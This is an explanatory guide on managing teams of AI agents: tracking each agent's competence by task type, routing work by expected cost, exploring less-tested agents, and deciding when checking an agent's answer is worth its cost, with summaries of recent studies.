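Pooling the results for both kinds of work gives 10 successes in 15 trials and an estimate of 11/17, or 0.65, which is accurate for neither. The estimate would also change if the agent received more sums next month, even if its ability stayed the same.

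Pooled scores can hide large differences between models, even when the sample is large. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) lists the scores of three small models on six language tests. Pooled over 6,023 questions, the models score 77%, 79% and 81%. But 4,848 of those questions come from one reading test on which all three do about equally well. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the models score 54%, 30% and 89%. An orchestrator with only the pooled scores would have little reason to avoid using the model that scored 30% for this kind of question.

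However, splitting the record leaves less evidence in each part. With 8 successes in 10 trials on contracts, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. With 2 in 5 on sums, it runs from about 12% to 77%, so the two intervals overlap a good deal. If the agent were equally good at both kinds of question, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of contracts about one time in six. The orchestrator should lean towards using this agent for contracts, but fifteen answers are too few to justify never giving it sums.

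A narrow task type can borrow evidence from a broader one. Instead of starting at one success and one failure, the estimate starts at the agent's overall rate, m, and treats that rate as worth k trials:

(successes + k × m) / (trials + k)

With m = 0.65 and k = 4, the estimate for sums is (2 + 2.6) / 9, or 0.51. After 20 correct sums in 50, it would be 0.42, and the overall rate would have little effect on it. Choosing k means judging how similar the task types are. For scanned and typed contracts, k should be very small, because the builder knows that the agent can't read scans.

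### Σ-Mem, a record without fixed task types

All of this requires someone to define the task types. Feng and colleagues' system, Σ-Mem, instead compares questions on a continuous scale of similarity. A central model, which is not trained further, reads each question, and the software turns the result into a direction, φ, which is a list of numbers scaled to length one. Questions that call for similar competence should have similar directions. Σ-Mem keeps its evidence outside the models, unlike Epistemic Context Learning, which trains models to judge their peers.

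For each agent the software keeps a competence matrix M, a square table of numbers that starts at zero. Once it learns whether the agent's answer was right, it updates the table:

new M = γM + ηcφφᵀ

Here c is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and η sets the size of the step. The decay γ, a number below one, shrinks everything already in the table. The term φφᵀ is the table of products of every pair of numbers in φ. To judge the agent on a new question, the software calculates φᵀMφ, where φ is now the new question's direction. Each past result then counts in proportion to the squared similarity between the old and new questions, so it counts fully if their directions are the same and not at all if they are at right angles.

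When every question points in the same direction, the matrix reduces to a single number. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, three successes raise it from 0 to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. A failure then lowers it to 0.9 × 2.71 − 1, or about 1.44. The number is a score, not a probability, and an endless run of successes would push it towards 10.

With two directions, the matrix can record competence at contracts and sums separately. If contract questions point along (1, 0) and sums along (0, 1), an agent that gets a contract question right and then a sum wrong scores 0.9 for contracts and −1 for sums. On a question that needs both, with direction (0.8, 0.6), the agent scores 0.64 × 0.9 − 0.36 × 1, or about 0.22.

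Feng and colleagues point out that no single result can change the matrix much. By Weyl's inequality, a theorem about symmetric matrices, one update shifts the matrix's strength along any main direction by at most η, apart from the decay. This protects well against one mistaken label, but not against a person or program that mislabels the same kind of answer every time.

Another matrix, G, records how the agents' results vary together. After each question, the software subtracts the team's average result from each agent's result and multiplies these differences for every pair of agents. It then decays G and adds the products. For example, if two agents are right and one is wrong, their results are 1, 1 and −1, and the average is 1/3. The product is about 0.44 for the two right agents and about −0.89 for each right agent paired with the wrong one.

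If all three agents are wrong, or all three are right, every difference is zero and the update adds nothing to G. So G records which agents differ from the rest, but not the failures that the whole team shares, which are the hardest to notice because the agents agree.

The same memory has three uses:

- **Steering a central model.** The software converts Mφ into a small adjustment to the central model's internal activity while it reads an agent's answer and judges whether to trust it. The comparison between "yes" and "no" gives each agent a score. The software then weighs every combination of right and wrong agents (eight, for three agents) by how well it fits these scores and G, and picks the agent most likely to be right.
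- **Routing.** The orchestrator sends the question to the agent with the highest φᵀMφ, before any agent has answered.
- **Weighted voting.** Agents that give the same answer add up their scores, and the answer with the highest total wins.

### What Σ-Mem achieved

The main test used 2,685 questions in mathematics, document search and coding, with answers from three small models. To change which agent was reliable, Feng and colleagues took questions that the strongest agent had answered correctly and at least one other had answered incorrectly, and swapped the two agents' answers along with their labels. At the highest setting, they did this for 90% of the eligible questions. Without the memory, the central model, Qwen3-0.6B, kept choosing the agent it had previously favoured about two-thirds of the time and answered 46.22% of questions correctly. With Σ-Mem, it switched to the newly reliable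 agent for most questions and answered 71.10% correctly.

That is a big improvement, but simpler methods did better here. Always choosing the newly reliable agent would have scored 75.79%. A running success count for each agent, using the formula above with a decay of 0.9 and no task types, scored 75.23%. After the swaps, one agent was best at nearly everything, so a more detailed record could add little.

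On the original answers, where each agent had its own strengths, the order reversed. The running count scored 51.43%, while Σ-Mem scored between 63.87% and 72.77% with the five central models. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the count keeping a single score per agent. Its short memory probably lowered its score too, since always choosing the best single agent would have scored 55.68%.

When Feng and colleagues swapped half the eligible answers, Σ-Mem made four of the five central models worse, by between two and four points. They describe this as faithful behaviour, because the history was ambiguous. That may be right, but a company using Σ-Mem would still get more wrong answers, and a memory ought to have less influence when its evidence is mixed. They also spread the swaps through a shuffled stream of questions, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent that has been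 reliable for months suddenly becomes unreliable.

On 17,403 questions from six other benchmarks, voting weighted by the memory got about 61% right, compared with 59.1% for a plain majority vote and 57.5% for the best single agent. The gains are modest, and the models had at most nine billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

All of these results depend on knowing the right answers. Feng and colleagues revealed the correct labels for between 5% and 100% of the questions, and accuracy rose with the share revealed. For each labelled question, their software also learned how every agent had done. A company that routes each question to one agent learns only how that agent did. If the search agent does badly at first, the orchestrator may stop using it and never register that it has improved. Sending the apparently weaker agent a few questions now and then avoids this with little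 extra work.

### How quickly to forget

Decay keeps old results from outweighing recent ones. With a decay of 0.9, the weights of all past results add up to 10, so the record effectively covers about ten events. With a decay of 0.99, it covers about a hundred. Suppose an agent has been right for so long that its score has reached its ceiling, and then an update makes it wrong every time. Its score turns negative after seven failures with a decay of 0.9, and after 69 with a decay of 0.99.

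In return, the longer memory makes the record steadier. For an agent whose competence stays constant, Feng and colleagues derive a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to √((1 + γ) / (1 − γ)), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the ratio about three times as large. A record that covers only ten events will regularly mark down a good agent after a short run of bad luck.

In Σ-Mem the matrix also decays after every question, whatever its type. If only one question in twenty concerns a scanned amendment, a decay factor of 0.9 will remove most of the last result on scans before the next one arrives. A builder who keeps separate counts can let each count decay only when a new result of its type arrives. This seems clearly better for rare tasks, with the date recorded so that people can see how old the evidence is.

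### When to start an entry afresh

Decay suits gradual change, such as suppliers adopting a new style of contract over time. A new model version is a sudden change with a known date, so the system shouldn't wait for 69 failures to reveal it. The harness results in *Blind Spots* suggest treating new tools and instructions in much the same way, since the wrong harness lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by more than a third.

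Suppose the search agent moves to a new model and gets 15 of 20 test questions on typed contracts right. If the builder simply adds these to the old 45 out of 46, the estimate is 0.90. If the old rate counts as only four trials, the estimate is 0.78, which is much closer to what the new agent has actually done. Sensible rules for the contracts team might be:

| Change | What to do with past results |
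|---|---|
| New model version | For every agent on that model, start a new configuration, count the old rates as a few trials at most, and rerun the whole test |
| New tool for one kind of task, such as reading scans | Start that task type again and spot-check the others |
| Reworded instructions | Rerun the test for the tasks they affect, and start again if the results differ |
| Access to more documents | Update what the agent can reach, and keep the results for the old documents |

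These rules are judgement calls, because none of the experiments above compared resetting an entry with leaving it alone. The old results should stay on file under the old configuration, in case the builder has to restore it.

A provider may change a model without notice. A short fixed test once a week will catch the larger changes. If the test has 20 questions, an agent that is normally right 96% of the time will get four or more wrong less than once in a hundred weeks, so four mistakes are reason enough to investigate.

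Human teams have a similar problem when one member replaces another. *Group cognition, membership change, and performance* (Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues, 2007) reports the replacement experiment described earlier. According to Lewis and Herndon, the damage came from errors in how members passed on and looked up knowledge, not from gaps in what the group had stored about who knew what. For agents, this would mean updating the instructions that route work as well as the directory entry. If the new search agent can read scans but the orchestrator's instructions still send every scan to the contracts desk, the team will work as if the entry had never been corrected.

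Changes in membership don't always harm a group. Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 groups of three to five people and found that those with a temporary guest or with absences performed better. They didn't measure the directory, so the result doesn't show that those groups kept better track of who knew what. It does fit with the gains from coaching in the replacement experiment. A newcomer may prompt people to question habits they otherwise wouldn't.

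A directory that works well may also cause problems in the long term. Anderson and Lewis (2005), in *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems*, simulated groups that learn by doing and lose knowledge as people leave and as some of it goes out of date. Their model suggests that a transactive memory system can make individuals so specialised that productivity later suffers. An AI agent keeps its skill at arithmetic without practice, but the record of that skill goes out of date. If the calculation agent has done every sum for a year, the company has no recent evidence about any other agent's arithmetic when it needs a substitute.

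## How to assign work by competence

Routing, the choice of which agent receives a task, affects both today's answer and the evidence that the directory will contain next month.

### The routing decision

Suppose an employee asks what it would cost to end the office cleaning contract early. The orchestrator first describes the task in the directory's terms, as finding the termination fee in a typed contract with no scanned amendment. It should also find out what the answer is for, because a mistake does much less harm in a rough budget than in a formal notice to the supplier.

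Next, the system drops every agent that can't reach the contract, lacks permission to read it, or can't do the work. It has to do this before comparing prices and success rates. Otherwise it could assign a scanned contract to a cheap agent that has a good record on typed contracts but can't read scans.

For the agents that remain, the orchestrator compares

expected cost = price + (1 − chance of success) × cost of a failure

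Say agent A charges $0.10 a question and is right 90% of the time, while agent B charges $1.50 and is right 97% of the time. Staff at the contracts desk can also answer, at $40 a question, and they are right 99.5% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

| Who answers | Expected cost if a failure costs $5 | Expected cost if a failure costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $0.60 | $2,000.10 |
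| Agent B | $1.65 | $601.50 |
| Contracts desk | $40.03 | $140.00 |

Agent A should do the rough budget and the contracts desk should do the formal notice. The better choice between two options changes when the cost of a failure exceeds the difference in their prices divided by the difference in their success rates. Agent B becomes better value than A when a failure costs more than $1.40 / 0.07, or $20, and the desk becomes better value than B above $1,540. These thresholds depend heavily on the success rates in the directory. If B is really right only 92% of the time, it is better value than A only when a failure costs more than $70.

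Researchers often write the same trade-off differently. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each model as (1 − λ)p − λc, where p is the predicted chance of success, c is a rescaled price, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much price matters. Choosing the model with the highest score is the same as choosing the one with the lowest expected cost when a failure costs (1 − λ)/λ in the units of c. A failure therefore costs four units at λ = 0.2 and one unit at λ = 0.5. A company that sets one λ for all its work treats a wrong budget figure and a wrong legal notice as equally expensive.

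The orchestrator then assigns the task. When it makes the choice, it should record the task type, the agent's configuration and the estimates it used. It should add the outcome later, since that may take weeks to arrive.

### Giving less-tested agents a chance

An orchestrator that always picks the agent with the highest estimated accuracy may never correct an early mistake. Suppose the regular agent is right 70% of the time, and a new agent that is right 80% of the time takes a three-question test. The new agent has about a one in ten chance of getting at most one question right. If it gets one right, the previous section's formula estimates its accuracy as (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 0.40. The orchestrator then never chooses it, so it gets no new results and the estimate stays at 0.40.

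Overestimates tend to correct themselves, because an overrated agent gets work and its failures lower the estimate. Most of the lasting errors under this rule are therefore underestimates.

Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because the player sees only the payout of the machine they chose. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) lists the standard remedies. One is to choose at random some of the time. Another is to add a bonus to the estimate of any option with little evidence. A third, Thompson sampling, randomly draws a success rate for each option that is plausible given its results so far, then picks the option with the highest draw, so uncertain options sometimes get chosen.

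Choosing at random some of the time is the easiest to explain and check, and a company can limit it to work where mistakes are cheap:

1. Pick a task type in which a failure costs little and staff can establish the right answer, such as fees for rough budgets.
2. Reserve a share of it, say 10%. If 200 such questions arrive in a month, 20 go to less-tested agents that have the necessary access and permission.
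3. Choose the 20 at random, so that the new agent doesn't get only the easy ones.
4. Have staff check all 20 answers, and mark the results as trials in the record.
5. Update the estimates each month. Reduce the share once it is clear which agent is better, and raise it again when a model changes.

If the new agent gets 16 of its 20 questions right, its total is 17 out of 23 and its estimate rises to 0.72. That's just above the regular agent's 0.70, so the orchestrator should start giving the new agent more of the work, but not all of it yet. If the new agent had been as bad as its test suggested, the trial would have caused about six extra mistakes, or $30 at $5 each, plus the staff's time. For formal notices, the new agent can answer the same questions as the regular agent without anybody using its answers.

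Good initial tests reduce the need for trials. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that first learns from every model's results on the same requests, then either stops learning or continues from the results of the models it chooses. A router that stops learning is cheap to run, but its estimates go out of date. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) uses earlier performance data to work out which models' results are related, so one model's result also provides some evidence about others. It reports that this speeds up learning.

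*Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the bonus method to assign parts of a task to agents. Its router first makes a shortlist, usually of three agents, based on how well each agent's description matches the work, its past success and its recent reliability. The router then uses that match and each shortlisted agent's workload, speed, reputation and availability to predict how well the agent will do, and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

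But past success helps decide who makes the shortlist, so an underrated agent may never receive the bonus. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this loss and analyze it separately. The bonus also depends on how unfamiliar an agent's combination of features is, not directly on how few tasks it has done, so a new agent whose figures resemble those of well-tested agents will get little help from it. A reserved share avoids both problems.

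### What routing studies have found

Most routing experiments choose among models rather than full agents. One large comparison, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, covers 10 routers, 33 models and 21 datasets. One part of it used 20 small models of similar size. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the averages:

| How the model was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
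| At random | 48.8 |
| RouterDC, the weakest router in this part | 61.3 |
| The best single model every time | 68.0 |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
| A model that answers correctly, whenever there is one | 91.6 |

Routers should be compared with the best single model, because beating random choice is easy. The best router beat that model by about four points, but RouterDC scored below it. Avengers, which groups similar questions and requires no neural-network training, came within about a point of the score for choosing the best model for each dataset. This suggests that the routers mostly learn which models are good at broad kinds of work, which a directory with sensible task types can also record.

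The other part used 13 large models that differed in price, including GPT-5. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. OpenRouter, a commercial router, was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from a different set of models. Response time matters too. Li and colleagues estimate that two models with similar accuracy and prices took 262 and 32 seconds to respond on a customer-service test.

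Lu and colleagues tested 21 routers on five benchmarks and found a similar pattern. The five best differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of them simply looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. Σ-Mem's routing rule, which favours agents that did well on similar questions, is closely related. Even the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect chooser, depending on the benchmark. Ten times as much training data, a larger text encoder and more thorough training raised eight routers' scores by only 1.24 points on average.

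Luck explains little of the gap between the routers and a perfect chooser. With many models, one will sometimes guess right, which raises the perfect chooser's score. To test how much this matters, Lu and colleagues took ten answers from each of the nine models in their benchmark and counted only the majority answer. The perfect chooser's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The routers lost most of their points on questions that few models could answer, where they kept choosing models that were strong overall. Lu and colleagues suggest letting a router see part of each model's attempt before it chooses.

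A company's orchestrator often has better information than these routers. The routers had to predict from a question's wording which model would get it right, and all the models saw the same question. In the contracts team, for example, a file's format shows that it is a scan, and the directory shows which agents can read scans. Routing on known differences in access and tools should therefore work better than these results suggest, although none of these benchmarks tests that kind of routing.

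For agents that share out the parts of a task, Guan and colleagues report larger gains. They tested versions of their system on 100 medical questions:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent | 51% |
| Random choice of agent | 52% |
| Agents taking turns | 48% |
| Learning from feedback, with an uncertainty bonus | 73% |
| Shortlist only, without learning | 74% |
| Shortlist and learning | 79% |
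| Shortlist, learning and division into subtasks | 86% |

Adding agents did little without a good way to choose among them. The shortlist alone did as well as learning alone, so a decent directory may provide much of the benefit before any exploration. The test had only 100 questions, though, so the results of the last two steps could be due to chance.

The comparison with single agents probably overstates Symphony-Coord's advantage. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 58% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, when it answered directly, while Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, scored 65.6% in a separate study. Symphony-Coord's lead over other multi-agent systems was 1.0 to 4.7 points, averaged over three tests. Its feedback also rewards an agent for agreeing with the final vote, which Guan and colleagues warn can reinforce mistakes the agents share.

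### When specialization is real

Routing can help only if the agents differ in ways that affect their results. A builder can create such differences by giving the agents different models, tools, information or detailed procedures. Giving copies of one model different job titles is much easier, but seems to do little on its own.

The Llama score comes from Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, which also has the most direct test of job titles. They gave GPT-4o-mini data-analysis tasks with either no role or the role of data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. They then replaced the titles with an expert's procedure or a tool that described the dataset. The table shows the results without a role name on four datasets, measured by F1, which is high only when a model finds most of the true cases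 and raises few false alarms.

| Dataset | No help | Expert procedure | Dataset tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

Adding a title alone changed no score by more than about half a point compared with having no role. The expert procedure made a large difference on Yelp and Volkert, with or without a title. The jump on Yelp was so large that the procedure probably gave the model decisive information about that dataset, so other tasks may gain less. The tool helped on WiFi and hurt on EU-IT, where Orogat and colleagues think it led the model towards features the model couldn't use. Access to more data does distinguish one agent from another, but it doesn't always improve results.

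GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the evidence is mixed. Guan and colleagues found that teams of five agents with different skills did best on medical questions, ahead of teams built from different models. However, they didn't isolate the effect of titles alone, and the gains were small with three agents.

Role names change how agents write, which can make a team look more specialised than it is. The "lawyer" and "accountant" in a log might be the same model with the same documents. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier correctly identified which of 43 assigned personas had written a text in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) found that roles made agents change their stated beliefs more often, but moved the group as a whole far less than mixing different models did.

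A builder can check whether two agents have different specialties by giving both the same sample of tasks from each specialty. If the "tax specialist" and the "contracts specialist" do equally well on tax questions, the directory shouldn't treat them as different.

Agents may also specialise without anyone assigning them roles. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 45 agents with the same prompt looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned sections of the projects' core code.

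With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about ten per million tokens against three. But about half of the group's findings were outside the core code, where the independent agents were told not to spend effort. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that the two approaches used a similar number of tokens per finding, though on the rounded figures the group's rate is still slightly higher, at about five findings per million tokens against three.

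Anthropic reports that the agents built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular kinds of vulnerability. So agents that start with identical prompts can develop different ways of working, and differences in tools and experience are more substantial than a difference in job title. But the experiment doesn't show that specialization produced the extra findings. The group could also choose where to look, share information and review one another's work, and Anthropic didn't test these separately. It also didn't report whether an agent was better at its own specialty than the other agents would have been.

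A fairer test would let independent agents search all the code with the same number of tokens. Another would swap the specialists' assignments halfway through to see whether they then found less. The group found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found. A company that wants to find as many as possible has good reason to use both methods.

Searching for bugs also suits a loose division of labour, because one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic had other groups of agents build a fantasy game, whose parts had to fit together. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, but all the games were bad, so this was a weak test of whether roles can help.

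### How much knowledge should overlap

Even if specialization is useful, it may not be best for each agent to know only its own field. Gupta and Hollingshead compared differentiated transactive memory, in which members have separate fields, with integrated transactive memory, in which their knowledge overlaps. They concluded in 2010 that the better arrangement depends on the task.

To list every supplier contract that expires in March, the contracts team can have several agents each search part of the archive, and it would be wasteful for all of them to read everything. But to decide whether the 2023 amendment replaces the fee in the packaging contract, one agent needs both documents. Lewis and Herndon describe how groups create new knowledge by finding links between what different members know. Agents are more likely to notice such a link if at least one of them knows enough about both fields.

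Some evidence from human groups favours dividing information over duplicating it. In *Should information be redundantly distributed among group members?* (Ohtsubo, 2005), groups of two or three people memorised clues to a logic puzzle that took seven clues to solve. In some groups everyone had to memorise all seven, and in others each person had only some of them. The groups of three in which each person had the fewest clues were the most likely to solve the puzzle. The benefit of dividing so few clues is probably smaller for agents, because an agent can easily keep all seven in its context. Dividing the reading makes more sense when there are thousands of pages of contracts.

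Overlap also provides a substitute when an agent fails or a provider withdraws its model. For each important kind of task, it's worth having a second agent that can do the work, preferably on a different model. The second agent can take the reserved share of low-stakes tasks, which keeps its record current.

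## When to rely on an agent and when to check its work

When an agent returns an answer, the orchestrator can act on it immediately or have it checked first. A second agent might repeat the work, a program might run tests, or a staff member might look at the signed contract. Each check takes time or money, so it makes sense to check only some answers.

### The basic rule

A check is worth making when

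chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an agent is wrong 5% of the time, a mistake costs $100, and a check catches 80% of mistakes. The check will catch a mistake in 4% of cases, saving $4 on average, so it is worth paying up to $4 for. If the agent is wrong only 1% of the time, the same check is worth at most $0.80. But high stakes can justify checking even this more reliable agent. If a mistake would cost $10,000, the check is worth up to $80.

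An agent's record on a type of task indicates how likely it is to make an error. The chance that a second agent will catch the error is easy to overestimate because it depends on the kind of mistake. If neither agent can read scans, the second agent's check of a scanned packaging contract won't catch the first agent's misreadings, however well it checks typed contracts.

The short rule also leaves out what happens after the check raises an alarm. Somebody has to sort out the flagged answer, and some of the alarms will be false. If sorting out an alarm costs R, the check is worth making when

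p × d × (L − R) − (1 − p) × f × R > c

Here p is the chance of an error, d the chance of catching it, L the loss, f the share of correct answers that the check wrongly flags, and c the cost of the check. In the 5% example, with R = 10 and f = 5%, the check is worth about 3.1 instead of 4.

Long before AI agents, W. E. Deming, a statistician known for his work on quality control, derived a similar rule for when factories should inspect parts. Papadakis, who applied it to several cases from manufacturing, explains that the right choice is always to inspect every part or none. If one part is worth inspecting, so is every other part of the same kind.

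But Deming's criterion assumes that somebody monitors the process continuously and that no batch made during a breakdown reaches the inspector. A company that uses an outside provider's model can't assume this, because the provider may change the model without notice. Checking one answer also gives evidence about the agent's next answers, so a few random checks are worthwhile even where the rule for a single answer doesn't justify checking. In several of Papadakis's cases, the process never became good enough for the factory to stop inspecting everything, and some agent tasks may also continue to need every answer checked.

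### Checks that can't change the decision

A check saves money only if someone acts on its result. In the 5% example, the check flags 4% of answers, and about 1.04% of the answers that pass are wrong. If the orchestrator sends every answer anyway, the expected loss is 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 1.04, which is still 5. The loss falls to 1 only if the orchestrator corrects the flagged answers.

Suppose the company is deciding whether to leave its packaging supplier, and a new supplier would save it $100,000. Leaving is worthwhile whether the termination fee is $40,000 or $20,000, so checking the fee can't change that decision. But when the company is about to pay the fee, checking it could save $20,000.

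Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* An agent has a delivery address that it stored 60 days ago, with a confidence of 0.72. It can reasonably send printed documents there without checking. Before sending something valuable, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it should decline to send the item. The stored address is the same in both cases, so no score that depends only on the address can produce the right behaviour in both.

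Wang and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect check at a suitable price, the best choice moves from acting to checking to declining as the stakes rise. Suppose the search agent has a 10% chance of being wrong about a fee. A second agent can check it for $2, and it judges right and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time. Instead of using the agents' answer, the orchestrator can hand the question to the contracts desk for $40. (For simplicity, assume that the desk is always right.)

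- If a mistake costs less than about $102, the orchestrator should use the answer unchecked.
- If it costs between $102 and $3,080, the orchestrator should have the second agent check the answer and send it to the desk if the check raises an alarm.
- If it costs more than $3,080, the question should go straight to the desk.

The check is a waste of money when a mistake would cost very little or a great deal, because the result doesn't change what the orchestrator should do. An answer that fails the check still has a 50% chance of being right, so if a mistake costs $50, the expected loss from using the answer is $25, which is less than the cost of asking the desk. An answer that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, so if a mistake costs $5,000, the expected loss is $61 and the orchestrator would ask the desk anyway.

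Two checks can also be useful together when neither is useful alone. For instance, approving a payment may require confirming both that the search agent found the right clause and that the calculation is correct. AMV-Guard, a program built by Wang and colleagues, decides when an agent should check its stored information. When it planned two checks ahead instead of one, the share of safe actions it allowed rose from 17% to 100%.

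They also tested what happens when an agent checks everything. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the figures were:

| Policy | Tasks completed | Runs with a harmful action | Average spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 35.5% | 19.5% | 0 |
| Always check | 11.0% | 8.5% | 5.6 |
| AMV-Guard | 28.0% | 10.0% | 2.1 |

Checking everything reduced harm but also blocked about 45% of safe actions. AMV-Guard prevented nearly as much harm and completed many more tasks. A simpler version that planned its checks in advance completed slightly more tasks than AMV-Guard (30.5%) but cost more, so the best argument for AMV-Guard is its lower cost. In another test, Wang and colleagues changed only the size of the possible loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones.

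### Paying for a better check

A stronger check can be worth running and still be a worse choice than a weaker one. Suppose again that an agent is wrong 5% of the time and each mistake loses 100 units of value. A check that catches 80% of mistakes and takes 1 unit to run gives an average net gain of 3 units. A check that catches 95% and takes 2 units gives a net gain of 2.75. The stronger check gains less because it takes 1 more unit to run but prevents only 0.75 more units of loss.

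The choice between a cheap check and a better one changes if the cheap one may have broken. A program that tests an agent's code, for example, may depend on the same faulty tool as the agent. Anand and Singh (2026) modelled this choice in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*. If a fault would cut the cheap check's catch rate from 80% to 20%, the better check becomes the right choice once the chance of a fault exceeds about 8%. If the better check is very expensive, though, the right response to a broken cheap check may be to stop checking altogether. Anand and Singh tested their results on simulated data, not on working agent teams, but it is still sound practice for a builder to occasionally put a known mistake through each check to see whether the check still catches it.

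### How well models decide when to check

An orchestrator that is itself a language model has to weigh all this up as it works. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 scenarios involving imperfect partners, such as advisers who disagree. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions in a row. Depending on the scenario, it might delegate a job, test a partner, help it or pay for a safer alternative. The prompt gives the costs and the rules for how partners behave, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly:

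Q(h, a) = E[cost now | h, a] + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

The expected cost Q of an action a is its average immediate cost plus the average cost of later decisions. The history h is everything the model has seen so far, and the sum covers each piece of feedback o that the action might produce. V is the expected cost after that feedback if the model makes the best choices from then on, and it is zero after the third decision. The best action has the lowest Q.

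In one scenario, a partner can do a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time at a type it is bad at. The model can delegate each job for free or buy a backup, which always succeeds but gives no evidence about the partner. On the last job, a failure costs 12 and the backup costs 3.5. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X. If that happens, the partner is equally likely to be good or bad at X.

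If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises to 87.5%, but the possibility of an update lowers this to 72.5%. Delegating the last job then has an expected cost of 3.18, slightly less than the backup. If the partner fails the first job, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 5.88, so the model should buy the backup. It should also buy the backup if it doesn't see the first job's result. Seeing that result saves about 0.23 on average, because after a success the model delegates the last job instead of buying the backup. The Y job's result doesn't help with that choice, because ability at Y is unrelated to ability at X.

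The models differed widely in how many scenarios they got entirely right. The table also covers 74 scenarios in which a model could pay to test one of two partners, one of which might then be replaced. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of these and a waste in the other 32.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
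| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Some of the low scores reflect formatting. An unreadable answer counted as an error and ended the scenario, so Qwen missed 98 later decisions and DeepSeek missed 82.

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not have lowered later costs. Others could have, but by less than the price of the test. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source, which would reduce its expected later losses by only 0.046. All seven models except Sol paid for the test. In 107 of the 108 needless tests, the models tested the partner that was certain to stay. They seem to have looked for information that would remain true, without working out whether they would use it.

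A model can also respond to evidence in the right direction but too strongly. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to one that rewarded performance after a partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even safer, more expensive one after a failure. Both models would pass a test that checked only whether an orchestrator becomes more careful after a failure.

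Ordinary work can also provide evidence about a partner. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed more about a partner. For example, a team planning a journey could book the routes that both advisers suggested, for an expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, for 1.860. Booking both would show only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which reduced the total expected cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet chose the immediate saving in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku did so in all 15. Yet in seven related scenarios where the model could buy the same kind of information as an audit, Sonnet bought it every time. A builder can help by arranging work so that the log shows which agent caused each success or failure.

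Telling a model the probabilities doesn't reliably fix its decisions. On 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact chances that each partner was good or bad. Luna corrected four mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six but made five new ones. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reports a far better result. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had to find a prize in one of three boxes and could look inside a box before choosing, with a penalty for each look. It followed the best strategy 94% of the time when given the probabilities and 23% of the time without them.

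The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Ding and colleagues' model had no way to know the probabilities until the researchers supplied them, whereas Chu and Huang's models could already work them out from the rules. The box game also needs only one comparison at each step. On more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether to look up a fact, supplying probabilities raised the average score in Ding and colleagues' study only from 0.283 to 0.293. They also found that models tend to follow fixed patterns. When reading data files, for instance, their model always ran a test before its first attempt, whatever the test cost.

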